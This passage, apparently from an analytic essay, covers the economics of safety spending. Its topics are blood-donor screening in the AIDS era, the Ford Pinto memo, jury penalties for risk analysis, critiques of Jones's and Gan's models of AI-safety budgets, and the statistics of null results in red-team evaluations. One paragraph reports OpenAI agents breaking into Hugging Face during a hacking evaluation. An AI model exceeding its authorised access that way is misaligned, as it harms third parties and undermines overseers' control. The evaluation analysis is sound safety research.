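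Alpha Therapeutics, which made clotting concentrate from the plasma of paid donors, acted much sooner. On 17 December 1982, before any official recommendation, it excluded donors who had been in Haiti or injected drugs, and men who had had sex with a man. Volunteer blood banks and gay groups objected when it announced this at the Atlanta meeting. The Institute of Medicine suggests that the company may have wanted to avoid lawsuits, protect its patients and distinguish itself from competitors. Other manufacturers may then have copied the policy so that their products wouldn't look less safe.

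If so, competition worked faster than regulation. The FDA took much of its advice from blood bankers, and according to Eckert it set weaker standards for volunteer donors than for paid ones, partly to protect the supply. It didn't ask blood banks to exclude every man who had had sex with another man until September 1985, almost three years after Alpha began excluding them.

But the contrast between Alpha and the blood banks is not clear-cut. Courts also tended to excuse manufacturers that followed FDA rules and industry custom, so fear of lawsuits can't fully explain Alpha's policy. Some non-profit services acted early too. By February 1983 New York's blood programme was asking at-risk donors to stay away or mark their blood for research, and 1.4% of donors excluded themselves through a confidential questionnaire.

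The plasma companies' caution also had limits. They questioned donors but didn't adopt surrogate testing in early 1983, and their trade association advised against using it widely until someone had studied its cost and effectiveness. Questioning donors cost little and was easy to advertise, while testing would have excluded far more plasma. Alpha's example alone isn't strong enough to overturn the Institute's finding on incentives.

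### Ford's fuel-leak memo

The best-known example of a company putting a price on its customers' lives is a memo that Ford wrote in 1973. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford's engineers had found in crash tests that rear-end collisions easily ruptured the fuel system of the Pinto, a small car. According to the magazine, executives decided to build it anyway because the factory machinery was ready. Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977) reproduced the memo's calculation:

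| | Number | Amount each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36 million |
| Serious burns prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of modifying cars and light trucks** | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

*The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, a 1991 article by the law professor Gary Schwartz, corrected the common belief that Ford had used these figures to decide against fixing the Pinto. According to the legal blog Overlawyered's summary, the memo was about American cars in general, not Pintos. It dealt with fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions, and didn't consider what Ford might have to pay in lawsuits.

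The memo supports Schwartz. Its heading names a rollover test, and it counts 12.5 million vehicles, far more than Ford could have sold of one small car in a year. Ford had prepared the analysis for the federal road safety agency, to argue against a proposed standard, and used that agency's value for a death. Nine years after Schwartz's article, MacCoun's *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* still gave the popular version, in which Ford rejected an $11 change to each Pinto because of a cost-benefit analysis.

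The memo is therefore a poor example of a firm counting only its own losses, because it included everyone's deaths at the government's valuation. The more serious problem was that this valuation was too low. With the other figures unchanged, the modification would have been worth its cost if a death was valued at about $690,000. A VSL of $12 million today is roughly $1.7 million in 1973 prices, and at that value preventing 180 deaths would have been worth about $300 million, more than twice the cost.

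The memo may also have overstated how many deaths the modification would prevent. The federal fuel-system standard reduced fires in car crashes but had no detectable effect on deaths. If the modification had prevented fewer than about 80 deaths and a similar number of serious burns, its costs would have exceeded its benefits even at the higher value.

None of this excuses the Pinto's design, which was a separate decision. In 1978 a California jury awarded $127.8 million to victims of a Pinto fire, although the judge later cut the punitive part from $125 million to $3.5 million. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford in a criminal case. Epstein notes that a conviction would have carried a fine of only $30,000, which would have been trivial for a company of Ford's size. The threat of prison can deter people with few assets, but courts can't imprison a company.

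### Do juries punish firms for calculating?

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages after a crash severely burned the passengers of a Chevrolet Malibu. The award was so high partly because the company had compared the risk of such burns with the cost of changing the design. Firms may conclude from such cases that it is safer not to make these comparisons.

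*Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi, 2000) tested whether jurors punish companies for analysing risks. Almost 500 people eligible for jury service each read a version of a case about a car accident. The versions differed in whether the company had analysed the risk before deciding not to improve the car's safety, and in what kind of analysis it had done. Participants who read that the company had done an analysis were more likely to award punitive damages, even if the analysis was sound and found that the improvement wasn't worth its cost.

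A company that placed a higher value on a life also faced a larger penalty. Viscusi thinks jurors used the company's figure as an anchor, or starting point, for deciding what to award. If so, a firm that used a VSL of $12 million could expect a heavier punishment than one that used $200,000, even though it would have bought more safeguards.

The participants read short descriptions and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear both sides and deliberate. But deliberation may not help. In other experiments, mock juries gave larger and less predictable awards than their members had individually favoured. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi found that mock jurors again punished companies for weighing risk against cost, but the awards varied with how the analysis was presented at trial.

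The problem may be worst for the unlikely but severe losses that safeguards against disaster are meant to prevent. Viscusi reports in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* that people made especially large errors when applying negligence rules to such losses, though state judges made fewer mistakes. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert criticised the case for limiting juries that Viscusi and a colleague had based on a related study of hindsight.

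Real verdicts are harder to interpret than experiments. A jury awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy was thrown from a minivan whose rear door had opened in a crash. Viscusi suggests that jurors were punishing the company for weighing risk against cost. But a better latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and $0.50 per van, or $600,000 for a million vans. At a VSL of $3 million, it was worth fitting if it had at least a 20% chance of saving one life. Chrysler believed the existing latch posed no significant risk, but the jury may have been right that the company should have replaced it. Judges later reduced the General Motors award and overturned the Chrysler one, so firms that look only at the verdicts will overestimate the danger of doing an analysis.

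Firms that expect such penalties may pay to avoid learning about a danger. Suppose the firm that bears 5% of the $2 billion harm would face a very large extra penalty if it ignored a positive test. It would then buy the safeguard after a positive result, so its expected cost would be $7.5 million with testing, before the price of the test, and $5 million without. It would therefore pay up to $2.5 million not to test, even though testing would lower everyone's combined expected cost by $83 million.

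The same penalty is useful if the law requires the test, because it makes the firm act on the result, but if testing is voluntary, it gives the firm a reason not to test. In *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, Viscusi argues that liability can improve safety by charging firms for falling short of the efficient level of safety. To do this well, courts would have to judge a firm by the precautions it took, not by whether it wrote down their cost.

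### Pressures inside organisations

Even if a firm would eventually bear much of the harm, the person who decides on a safeguard may not. Suppose the firm bears half of the $2 billion, so that the test is worth $38 million to it. If the harm emerges evenly over 20 years and the manager expects to leave in three, only 15% of the firm's losses occur while the manager is there. That is 7.5% of the total harm, just below the share at which the test becomes worth anything. A manager who counted only those losses would ignore the test, although the firm's owners should want it.

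Separate budgets have a similar effect. A product team may pay for a safety test and miss a deadline because of it, while the legal department pays for any lawsuits. In the British hepatitis C case, regions had to pay for screening from their existing budgets, but much of the benefit would have come decades later in lower costs for treating liver disease. Paying for tests from a central budget can help, but whoever controls that budget then has little reason to refuse a test that is poor value.

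Fear of blame can lead an organisation to spend too little on safety before a disaster and too much after one. A manager who delays a product has to defend a visible cost, and nobody can identify the people the delay protected. Once a disaster has happened, people can identify the victims and blame managers for not protecting them. This may help to explain why American blood services rejected a worthwhile test in 1983 but later bought tests for viral genes that were poor value, although opinions about the risk had also changed.

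### What AI developers have reason to pay for

AI developers also pay for safeguards that mostly protect other people. By a simple economic argument, a developer will fund safety work until another dollar spent on it would benefit the company no more than another dollar spent on making its systems more capable. The benefits of safety work can include protecting the company's brand and avoiding lawsuits and regulation. Harm to outsiders would then affect the safety budget only to the extent that it also hurts the company.

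Suppose a $10 million evaluation would prevent $100 million of expected harm, of which the developer would bear 10%. The evaluation would save the developer $10 million, so if the developer could earn $15 million by spending the same money on capabilities, it would do that instead. If the developer's share of the harm rose to 20%, the evaluation would save it $20 million and become the better investment.

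Incidents in 2026 may have raised the commercial return on safety for AI developers. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking abilities. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. A public failure can make customers and regulators less forgiving, so that the developer bears more of any future harm. It can also persuade the developer that such harm is more likely than it thought. The pause is consistent with a higher commercial return on safety, but it is weak evidence of a lasting change in spending. OpenAI's staff may also have wanted to prevent harm for its own sake.

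The economic argument implies that when charities pay for AI safety work that a developer would have done anyway, they mainly free the developer's money for other uses. This seems right for work on one company's products, but less so for published research. A developer gains only part of the benefit of methods that its competitors can also use, so it may not fund them even when they would be worth the money to the industry as a whole.

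Some people expect safety effort to rise after visible failures and fall when there are none. They conclude that preventing small failures could be useless or even harmful, because it would remove the warnings that lead governments to act. Leaving known problems unfixed for this reason is risky, since small failures can hurt people and the next one may not be small. Warnings may also come too late, as with AIDS, where reported cases lagged years behind infections.

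Higher commercial returns would not solve the judgment-proof problem. A developer that has lost customers over one incident has good reason to prevent another like it. But if a disaster would bankrupt the developer, one ten times worse would not increase the developer's own loss.

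## How much a society should spend on catastrophic AI risk

An AI developer can't lose more than it owns, so its safety budget is a poor guide to how much society should spend.

The best-known attempt to calculate this amount is economist Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Jones values an American life at $10 million, close to the figures US agencies use. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger lasts two decades, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5% of GDP per person a year. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

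But $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how much of the risk the money would remove, so Jones built a model that includes this.

### How the model works

A person divides an income y between consumption c and safety spending x, to maximise

u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × βV

Here u(c) is the well-being from consumption during a period of danger, and δ(x) is the chance that everyone dies at the end of it. V is the well-being from the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it comes later. Jones assumes that spending lowers the risk as follows:

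δ = δ0 × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^n]

Total spending, n, is measured in years of GDP. In the baseline, the risk without any spending (δ0) is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of this risk (φ), and each year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that remains (ξ). The first year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, the second lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount lowers it below 0.5%.

Spending is at its best level when the last dollar does as much good by reducing the risk as it would if people consumed it. Jones rearranges this condition into

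s / (1 − s) = elasticity × remaining risk × value of life

where s is the share of income spent on safety. The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is about 180, because $10 million is about 180 years of average American consumption. With an elasticity of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, which Jones offers as a lower bound. Jones's slides from July 2025 reach the same 1.8% with an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, which suggests how loosely the evidence constrains either number.

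The period of danger lasts ten years in the baseline. A longer period gives people more years in which to spend, and leaves them with fewer years of life to lose at the end of it. The full model gives these results:

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
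| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 |
| Danger lasts 5 years | 16.9 |
| Danger lasts 20 years | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 |

Very effective spending lowers the best budget, because less money is then enough.

### The simulations

Jones doesn't claim to know any of these inputs, so he ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. He then repeated the exercise twice, once counting a future generation as large as the present one, and once letting the risk go as high as 10%. Jones's August 2025 slides give the same results as the March paper:

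| | Present people only | One future generation | Risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best spending, % of GDP a year | 8.1 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| Runs that favour at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Runs that favour spending nothing | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

The runs that favour spending nothing combine a low risk with ineffective spending. The percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not probabilities in any strong sense. If he had drawn the effectiveness of spending from a lower range, more runs would have favoured spending nothing.

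### More than the risk is worth

The baseline answer fails a simple comparison of costs and benefits. At $10 million per life, completely removing a 1% risk is worth about $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. US GDP is about $31 trillion, so spending 15.8% of it each year for ten years would cost about $49 trillion. In the model, this spending removes only a third of the risk, which is worth about $11 trillion.

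The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones measures income in ten-year periods when he calculates how much risk the spending removes, so a year's GDP is a tenth of income. But he values remaining life at 180 times income, a figure measured in years of consumption. In ten-year periods it is 18. He therefore weighs ten years of risk reduction against roughly one year of cost.

With the value of life corrected, the best spending is zero in the baseline and in every other case in the first table except the one with a future generation, where it is about 5% of GDP a year. By a rough calculation, the best spending would be above zero in only about 15% of the runs in the main simulation, instead of 67%. The 1.8% lower bound has a similar problem. It is a share of one year's GDP to be spent over the whole period, so over ten years it comes to about 0.2% of GDP a year.

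None of the three economists who comment on the paper below raised this problem. Gilson (2026) still gave the average as slightly more than 8% in an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school.

After the correction, the best amount to spend depends much more on the size of the risk and the effectiveness of the spending. With the other baseline values unchanged, some spending is still worthwhile if the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a risk of 5%, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year, and at 10% it is again 15.8%.

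### How large is the risk?

Jones supports his risk estimate with a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers. Their median answer for the chance of an existential catastrophe was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. His estimate of 1% is lower, but the figures are not directly comparable, because the survey questions also covered outcomes in which humans survive but permanently lose control of their future, and were not specifically about the next ten years.

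In a conference talk, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (slides dated 2023, presumably by mistake, since they discuss the 2025 paper), the economist Danial Lashkari lists reasons to distrust the survey. People handle small probabilities badly, and vivid stories can make an event seem more likely. He also quotes critics who think the organisers' worries about extinction influenced the wording of the questions. These problems mean that the survey can't distinguish well between a 1% risk and a 5% risk, though they don't show that the true risk is below 1%. In the corrected model, optimal spending is zero at 1% and 8% of GDP at 5%.

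Lashkari also suggests allowing for *ambiguity aversion*, a dislike of unknown probabilities. A cautious society might choose the budget that does best under the least favourable probabilities it considers plausible. If the main doubt is about the size of the risk, this rule favours spending more. But if the doubt is about whether safety spending works, the rule favours spending nothing, because the least favourable assumption is that the spending has no effect. Maximin led to rejecting the safeguard in the earlier product example for the same reason.

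### One shared risk

The value of a statistical life (VSL) works only for small risks, but 1% is still small enough. In the earlier model, someone with $1 million would pay up to about $95,600 to remove a 1% risk, close to the $100,000 that the VSL implies. It is harder to decide whether the extinction of humanity is only as bad as the deaths of everyone alive. Lashkari and the economist Judith Chevalier both doubt that it is.

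In *Existential AI risk* (2025), Chevalier generously estimates that the United States has spent $3 billion protecting itself from asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She guesses that this lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 0.0012 percentage points. That is $3 billion / (0.000012 × 340 million), or about $0.75 million per expected life saved, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones's model uses after allowing for ten years of ageing.

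This is good evidence that governments won't spend what Jones recommends, but weak evidence that they shouldn't. Past spending is an unreliable guide to what safety is worth, because blood services paid far more than the VSL to prevent some infections and rejected measures against others that cost far less than the VSL. Chevalier accepts that Jones's benchmark may be right if extinction is as bad as the sum of individual deaths, and suggests that the public may find such low probabilities hard to judge.

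Chevalier's other explanation is *free-riding*. A country that pays to prevent extinction protects everyone, including countries that pay nothing. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for others to act, and AI makes this worse because countries that develop it quickly expect large profits. Jones's calculation counts only American lives, so a government that followed it would still spend less than the worldwide benefits could justify.

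Counting future people would raise the figure further. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, warn that arguments based on all future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, which democratic governments can't ask for. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. In the corrected version of Jones's model, though, a 1% risk justifies spending only if we count at least some future people. The case for large budgets may depend on counting future generations more than Jones suggests, unless safety spending works better than he assumes.

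### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the disease threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. He argues that a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous.

This shows that people will give up a lot of income to avoid death, but not how much they should give up. Jones acknowledges that there is little reason to think the 4% was the right amount, and that the pandemic was short. People who stayed at home also reduced their own risk immediately, as Chevalier notes, whereas someone who pays for AI safety research gets almost none of the benefit personally. Officials could also count Covid-19 deaths every week to see whether their measures were working, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

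Lashkari raises climate change as another possible parallel, but notes that its trends are more predictable and its catastrophes more concrete. He puts American spending on preventing climate change at about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, near the bottom of Jones's range, though this figure too shows only what a country spends, not what it should spend.

### What would the money buy?

The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption about how much safety spending lowers the risk. Jones ends his July slides by asking what evidence there is on this, and the paper offers none. His baseline assumption is also strange, because under it, lowering the risk by a quarter of a percentage point takes $31 trillion. The first $1 billion would lower the risk by about 1 in 9 million.

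A break-even calculation avoids having to guess how effective the spending would be. The table shows how much of a 1% risk ten years of spending must remove for the benefits to Americans alone to cover the cost, if each life is valued at $10 million.

| Spending per year | Total over ten years | Share of a 1% risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 billion | 0.03% |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 3% |
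| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | $3.1 trillion | 9% |
| $2.5 trillion (8.1% of GDP) | $25 trillion | 74% |

The first row requires very little: an extra $1 billion a year would be worthwhile if it removed one part in 3,400 of the risk, and well-chosen research could very likely do that. The last row seems implausible, since nobody knows how to remove three-quarters of the risk at any price. Jones calls $100 billion a year "straightforward" to justify. That is reasonable if the true risk is around 1%, but the money would still have to remove 3% of the risk, and no one has shown that it would.

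The right budget also depends on the shape of Jones's risk formula, which implies that the second $100 billion does almost as much good as the first. In most research, the first money pays for the best people and the most promising ideas, so later spending does less good. If AI safety is similar, the right budget could be many times the present one but still far below 1% of GDP.

A more basic objection is that a government may not be able to buy safety without also slowing AI development. Joshua Gans, an economist who heard the paper presented, writes in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically. This overlooks research that might make such systems safer, but Gans is right that nobody has shown it would work on them. Lashkari similarly says that most proposed safety measures also affect the speed of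 AI development. He adds that all American investment in AI is only about 1% of GDP, so Jones's average would mean spending eight times as much on making AI safe as on building it.

If safety mostly means going slower, its main drawback is that AI's benefits arrive later, which the model leaves out. Jones considered these benefits in an earlier paper, which the August slides summarise. In that paper, quite risk-averse people who expected AI only to make them richer would accept at most a 2% chance of extinction. If they also expected it to halve death rates by curing diseases, they would accept about 25%, because from a selfish point of view dying from AI is no worse than dying of cancer.

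Lastly, Lashkari suggests that governments treat this as a decision they will make repeatedly, because they will learn more about the danger as AI develops. This favours starting with a budget that is clearly worthwhile and increasing it if the spending seems to work, much as Russell Alexander wanted to do with the swine flu vaccine.

### Lives for $5,000

Some readers object that it makes no sense to pay $10 million to save a life when the best charities can save one in a poor country for about $5,000. The usual reply is that $10 million is the most that Americans would pay for their own safety, while $5,000 is the lowest price at which a life can be saved. Similarly, someone in a desert may be willing to pay $50 for a glass of water, but has no reason to pay that much if a shop sells it for $1.

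The reply is correct, but how much it helps depends on who is spending. For a government that would otherwise leave the money with its own taxpayers, the VSL is the right comparison. Donors who care equally about everyone should look for the lowest cost per life. For them, $1 billion of AI safety work must save 200,000 lives on average to match the charities. With about 8 billion people alive, that means lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 40,000, a much larger reduction than the 1 in 3.4 million that would justify the spending for Americans at $10 million per life. Donors who also count future generations would accept a smaller reduction.

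### Dividing a laboratory's computing power

Safety research on advanced AI needs computing power as well as money. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) takes as given how much customers should sacrifice for safety and asks where the extra computing power should come from and when the developer should use it.

In Gan's model, a developer starts by using 50% of its computing power for capability research, 45% for serving customers and 5% for safety research. Over 18 months its AI advances from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. The chance of losing control of the AI in a given month depends on three things:

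monthly danger = (danger of the current system + danger per step forward × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A developer that goes slower is exposed to each system for more months, but it has more time to build up safety knowledge, which lowers all later danger by the same proportion. In the baseline, half of the learning happens without dedicated computing power. The other half depends on computing power devoted to safety and has diminishing returns, so doubling safety's share of computing power from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

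A regulator then chooses the shares that minimise the risk, within two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no advance may be delayed by more than 12 months. If the extra computing power for safety is taken from customers at a constant rate, safety's share can rise to about 15%.

Whether customers or capability research should give up the computing power depends on how much of the capacity that research no longer needs after the 18 months can go to customers. If customers can use all of it, delay deprives them of a lot of services, and taking computing power from them reduces the risk by about a third more than taking it from research, for the same loss of services. If they can't use any of it, taking computing power from research is better by a similar margin. The two options are equally good when customers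 can use 63.5% of the freed capacity.

The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than about 64% of the computing power. Gan says that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs were for uses other than serving paying customers, which would make research the cheaper source. But in the paper's table, the share for Anthropic's paying customers is at most 27% to 38%, so the remainder could be as low as 62%, just under the threshold.

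The developer should also do more of its safety work early, because early knowledge protects against all later danger. In the baseline, the ratio of computing power used for safety to computing power used for customers should fall by at least 10% a month while both can still change freely. If the developer follows this timing and takes the computing power for safety from customers, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

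These reductions follow largely from the assumptions. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as Gan assumed, slowing capability research would by itself increase the risk. The model also leaves out how rivals would respond, and its baseline assumes that the danger ends once the AI reaches its final level.

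Because nobody knows how productive safety research will be, Gan also looks for fixed shares that a regulator could commit to in advance. The regulator applies minimax regret to several possible versions of safety research, including some in which knowledge fades or becomes less useful for stronger AI. Committing early has little downside in the versions Gan tested, unless safety research also speeds up capability research. That exception matters a lot because methods that make AI more reliable usually make it more useful too. The result also depends on which versions Gan included.

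Gan's shares are much smaller than Jones's when both are expressed as percentages of GDP. If American AI investment is about 1% of GDP, spending 15% of that investment on safety would cost about $47 billion a year, or 0.15% of GDP.

### What is spent now

No reliable total exists for current spending on AI safety. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page on an anonymous wiki, estimates that the world spent between $700 million and $1.25 billion in 2025:

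| Source | Estimate for 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI developers | $400–700 million |
| Philanthropy | $150–250 million |
| Governments | $100–200 million |
| Universities | $50–100 million |

More than half of this is a guess about companies' internal budgets. It includes training models on human feedback, which also makes them better products. The figure may be too low for 2026. A developer that spent $10 billion a year on computing power for research, and used 6% of it for safety, would spend $600 million on that alone. (Gan cites 6% as Anthropic's share in one week of 2026.)

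The other figures are not much more reliable. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, but the wiki puts philanthropy ahead in 2025. The wiki also reports government spending growing by at least 50% a year, while Chevalier writes that the US government cut its spending on AI risk in its 2026 budgets. Philanthropy seems to be growing quickly. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the grant-making organisation Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and the bulletin's estimate for 2026 is several times the 2025 figure.

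Even so, correcting these errors would not close the gap. If the world spends $1 billion a year, that is a hundredth of the $100 billion Jones finds easy to justify and about a fiftieth of the amount implied by Gan's 15%. If the true figure were five times as high, it would still be far below both.

It is less clear how quickly spending should grow, because good researchers and projects are limited. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate that philanthropists could soon have $37 billion to $100 billion a year to give to all causes, and asks how much of it AI safety could use well. If a tenth went to AI safety, the field would have to spend several times its present budget.

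## What tests can show about rare failures of AI systems

How much to spend on AI safety depends heavily on how dangerous AI systems are. Developers investigate this mainly with *evaluations*, structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do. A typical evaluation gives a system several hundred harmful requests and counts how many it helps with. If it helps with none, the evaluation has a *null result*. A null result is good evidence that harmful answers aren't common, but it may be almost no evidence about whether they occur rarely.

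### The rule of three

Suppose a system gives harmful answers at a rate p, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no harmful answer in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest harm rate that is still reasonably plausible after a null result, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*, and it gives a 95% upper bound on the harm rate. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand usually get the credit for their 1983 article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*, although *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule to a 1975 discussion in the medical literature. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering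 and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed that none of their patients had died.

The rule also applies to AI systems. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a system that refuses all of them could still have a harm rate of about 1 in 174. At that rate, a system that received a million similar requests a day would give more than 5,000 harmful answers.

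The true harm rate can be far below the upper bound, so the bound is not an estimate of it. Hanley and Lippman-Hand give the example of a new X-ray dye that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, for which the rule gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The old dye caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and at that rate there is a 78% chance that 167 patients would have none. The null result is therefore very weak evidence that the new dye is safer, and a doctor who used 1.8% as the new dye's risk would reject it for no good reason.

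Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that doctors should start from what they already know. Suppose they expect the new dye's risk to be about 0.15% and are 95% sure that it is below 0.75%. In the paper's model, the 167 patients then lower the estimate to 0.022%. The drop is surprisingly large because the model treats the doctors' earlier knowledge as worth only 28 patients. If that knowledge were worth 5,000 patients, the estimate would fall only to 0.145%. Starting from existing knowledge is sensible, but when nothing has gone wrong yet, the estimate depends a lot on how much confidence that knowledge deserves.

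### How much a null result should change beliefs

In a July 2026 preprint, Kaur asks how far a null result should lower the odds that a system is dangerous. The answer depends on the *likelihood ratio*, the chance of the result if the system is dangerous divided by the chance of the same result if the system is acceptable. The odds of danger after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a result with a ratio close to 1 is almost no evidence.

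Kaur compares a dangerous system that has a harm rate of p with an acceptable one that has half that rate. For a null result in n trials,

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

The table shows how much a null result on 520 prompts should change the estimate of someone who initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is dangerous.

| Harm rate of a dangerous system | Chance that it passes all 520 trials | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger after a null result |
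|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 49% |

Finding no failures in a test is strong evidence that a system is safe if dangerous systems fail once in 100 trials, but almost no evidence if they fail once in 10,000.

Kaur notes that a null result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. This is true if dangerous systems fail once in 100 trials, but the comparison is slightly misleading, because a single failure in 520 trials would then also be evidence that the system is acceptable. A dangerous system would be expected to fail about five times. If dangerous systems fail less than about once in 750 trials, the single failure is the stronger evidence. It can at most double the odds that the system is dangerous, because dangerous systems fail only twice as often as acceptable ones in this comparison. But a failure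 that evaluators can reproduce also proves that the system is capable of the harm, which no null result can rule out.

### How many trials are enough

The *loss ratio* is the cost of releasing something dangerous divided by the cost of needlessly holding back something safe. If it is 100, a developer should release the system only if the odds of danger are at most 1 to 100. The odds after the test are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so a null result justifies release only if its likelihood ratio is no higher than

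1 / (loss ratio × prior odds of danger)

With a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds, this threshold is 0.01. The middle column below shows Kaur's figures for the trials needed to reach it, and the last column shows the same calculation for an acceptable system that almost never fails.

| Harm rate of a dangerous system | Trials needed if an acceptable system fails half as often | Trials needed if an acceptable system almost never fails |
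|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 | 46,050 |

The last column is probably the better guide when the loss ratio is this high. If harm is proportional to the harm rate, an acceptable system that fails half as often as a dangerous one does half as much damage. The loss from releasing the dangerous system could then be 100 times the loss from holding back the acceptable one only if the acceptable system's expected harm nearly cancelled its benefits. A loss ratio of 100 makes more sense if acceptable systems are far safer than dangerous ones.

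The rarity of the harm affects the number of trials needed much more than the stakes do. A harm that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many trials, but raising the loss ratio from 100 to 10,000 only doubles the number. The number also depends on the prior odds. In the earlier product example, the loss ratio was about 40 and the chance of a defect was 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, so the threshold is 19/40, or about 0.48. If a defective product failed in 1 trial in 100 and an acceptable one in 1 trial in 200, about 150 trials without a failure would be enough.

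Kaur examined eight public test suites. The largest had 2,100 questions, which is enough for the first row of the table but not the second. It is a multiple-choice quiz and doesn't try to elicit harmful behaviour. Comparing two systems is harder than checking one. A developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new version had halved a harm rate of 1 in 100. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

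The preprint has a single author, and its harm rates are assumed, not measured. It can therefore show how many trials a given harm rate would require, but not how often real systems fail. The arithmetic is easy to check, though, and Kaur doesn't claim that the mathematics is new.

### One good test or thousands of weak ones

Testers need many trials when each one is unlikely to reveal a failure. If a dangerous system answers only 1 harmful request in 1,000, its refusal of one request is almost no evidence that it is safe. A team of skilled testers who spend days trying to make the system misbehave may produce much stronger evidence.

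Suppose such a team would succeed against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. It would then fail against 10% of dangerous systems and 90% of acceptable ones, so a null result has a likelihood ratio of 1/9. The test in the product example, with 90% sensitivity and specificity, was equally good. Kaur calculates that matching this would require about 4,400 prompts if a dangerous system failed on 1 prompt in 1,000 and an acceptable one on 1 in 2,000. Three independent failed attempts would give a likelihood ratio of 1/729, well below the threshold of 0.01, which would require 9,204 prompts to reach by prompting alone.

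Each attempt counts as one trial, even if a tester writes 100 prompts, because prompts written in response to the system's last answer are not independent. To run a second trial, the developer needs to start again with different testers who don't know what the first ones tried.

### Testing the test

These savings depend on the test being as good as the developer thinks. To check this, the developer needs to try the test on a system already known to be dangerous, such as a copy without safety training. If the testers would succeed against only half of dangerous systems instead of 90%, a null result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.56, not 0.11.

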